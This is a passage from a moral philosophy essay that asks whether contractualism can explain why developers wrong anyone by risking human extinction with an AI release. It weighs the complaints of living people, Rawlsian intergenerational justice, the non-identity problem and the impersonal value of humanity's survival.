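
People alive now are the most obvious ones to object to a developer risking extinction. Each of them would lose the rest of her life in a catastrophe, so the developer owes her a justification whatever we think about future people. When the risk is several percentage points, her complaint is enough to rule out most reasons for taking it.

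Counting only the complaints of the living makes extinction seem less distinctive than most people think it is. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war. For a contractualist who counts only the living, the strongest complaint against either war is 10 points, and the second war merely adds victims. The complaint also disappears if the gamble is good for everyone now alive, as Bostrom thinks it could be. The developer could then justify the release to every person who counts, even if it would probably end humanity.

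A contractualist can add a little to an existing person's complaint about dying in a catastrophe. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people value in their own lives, such as searching for cures or carrying on a tradition, depends on others living after them. Scanlon doesn't limit complaints to well-being, so a person could object to losing that future as well as her life. But the objection would still be hers, not that of the people who would have lived, and she might reasonably give up that future in exchange for a long enough life of her own.

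Rawls brings other generations in by having his parties choose principles without knowing which generation they belong to. They must agree on principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that such parties would care greatly about preventing extinction and permanent tyranny, because both would destroy people's ability to act justly and to pursue a good life. Ord estimates the total risk of such catastrophes over the next century at about 1 in 6, and no generation would want its predecessors' negligence to have left it with a danger of that size. Porter and Gibbons also doubt that justice requires democracy, since voters and politicians tend to neglect distant risks, though they don't claim to know that another system would do better.

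Porter and Gibbons say that the non-identity problem doesn't arise, because the parties represent a generation that exists and because justice requires cooperation between generations, whoever their members are. This reply works well for dangers that one generation leaves to the next. If we build AI systems that could kill people in 2100, whoever is alive then can object. It works less well for extinction that happens now. Every party knows she belongs to some generation, so she knows that nobody before her wiped out humanity. She has reason to want protection in her own lifetime and from risks she inherits, but no reason of her own to worry about generations that never exist.

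One could avoid this by having the parties also represent possible people, who don't know whether they will be born. They would then have reason to favour a very large population, perhaps even at a low standard of living, to improve their chances of existing. Even without this change, a follower of Scanlon would have to accept the kind of veil of ignorance that Frick rejected.

The remaining option is that causing extinction is wrong for reasons unrelated to justifying ourselves to anyone. Scanlon allows for this, since he presents contractualism as an account of what we owe to each other, which is only part of morality. Frick has argued elsewhere that humanity is valuable in itself and that preserving it is a fitting response to that value. A contractualist can agree and still hold that people who are never born have no complaint.

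Kumar describes a problem with treating our duties to the future as impersonal. What people owe one another normally takes priority over other reasons. If workers are owed protection for their jobs, and our reasons to limit climate change are only impersonal, it becomes natural to put the jobs first. Likewise, if the only objection to a small risk of extinction is based on the value of humanity, a patient whom the new system would cure can say that the developer owes her the cure but owes nothing to humanity as such.

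Frick handles such problems by letting outside reasons override individual complaints when enough is at stake, as he did for the large mine. If those reasons include the well-being of everyone who might live, they will nearly always override the complaints, and a donor who followed them would stop paying for malaria nets. If they include only the value of humanity's survival, the number of future people makes no difference, and the donor might still choose the nets. But that value is not a burden on anybody, so contractualists cannot compare it with a child's death as they compare one person's complaint with another's, and Frick would need some other way to weigh them.
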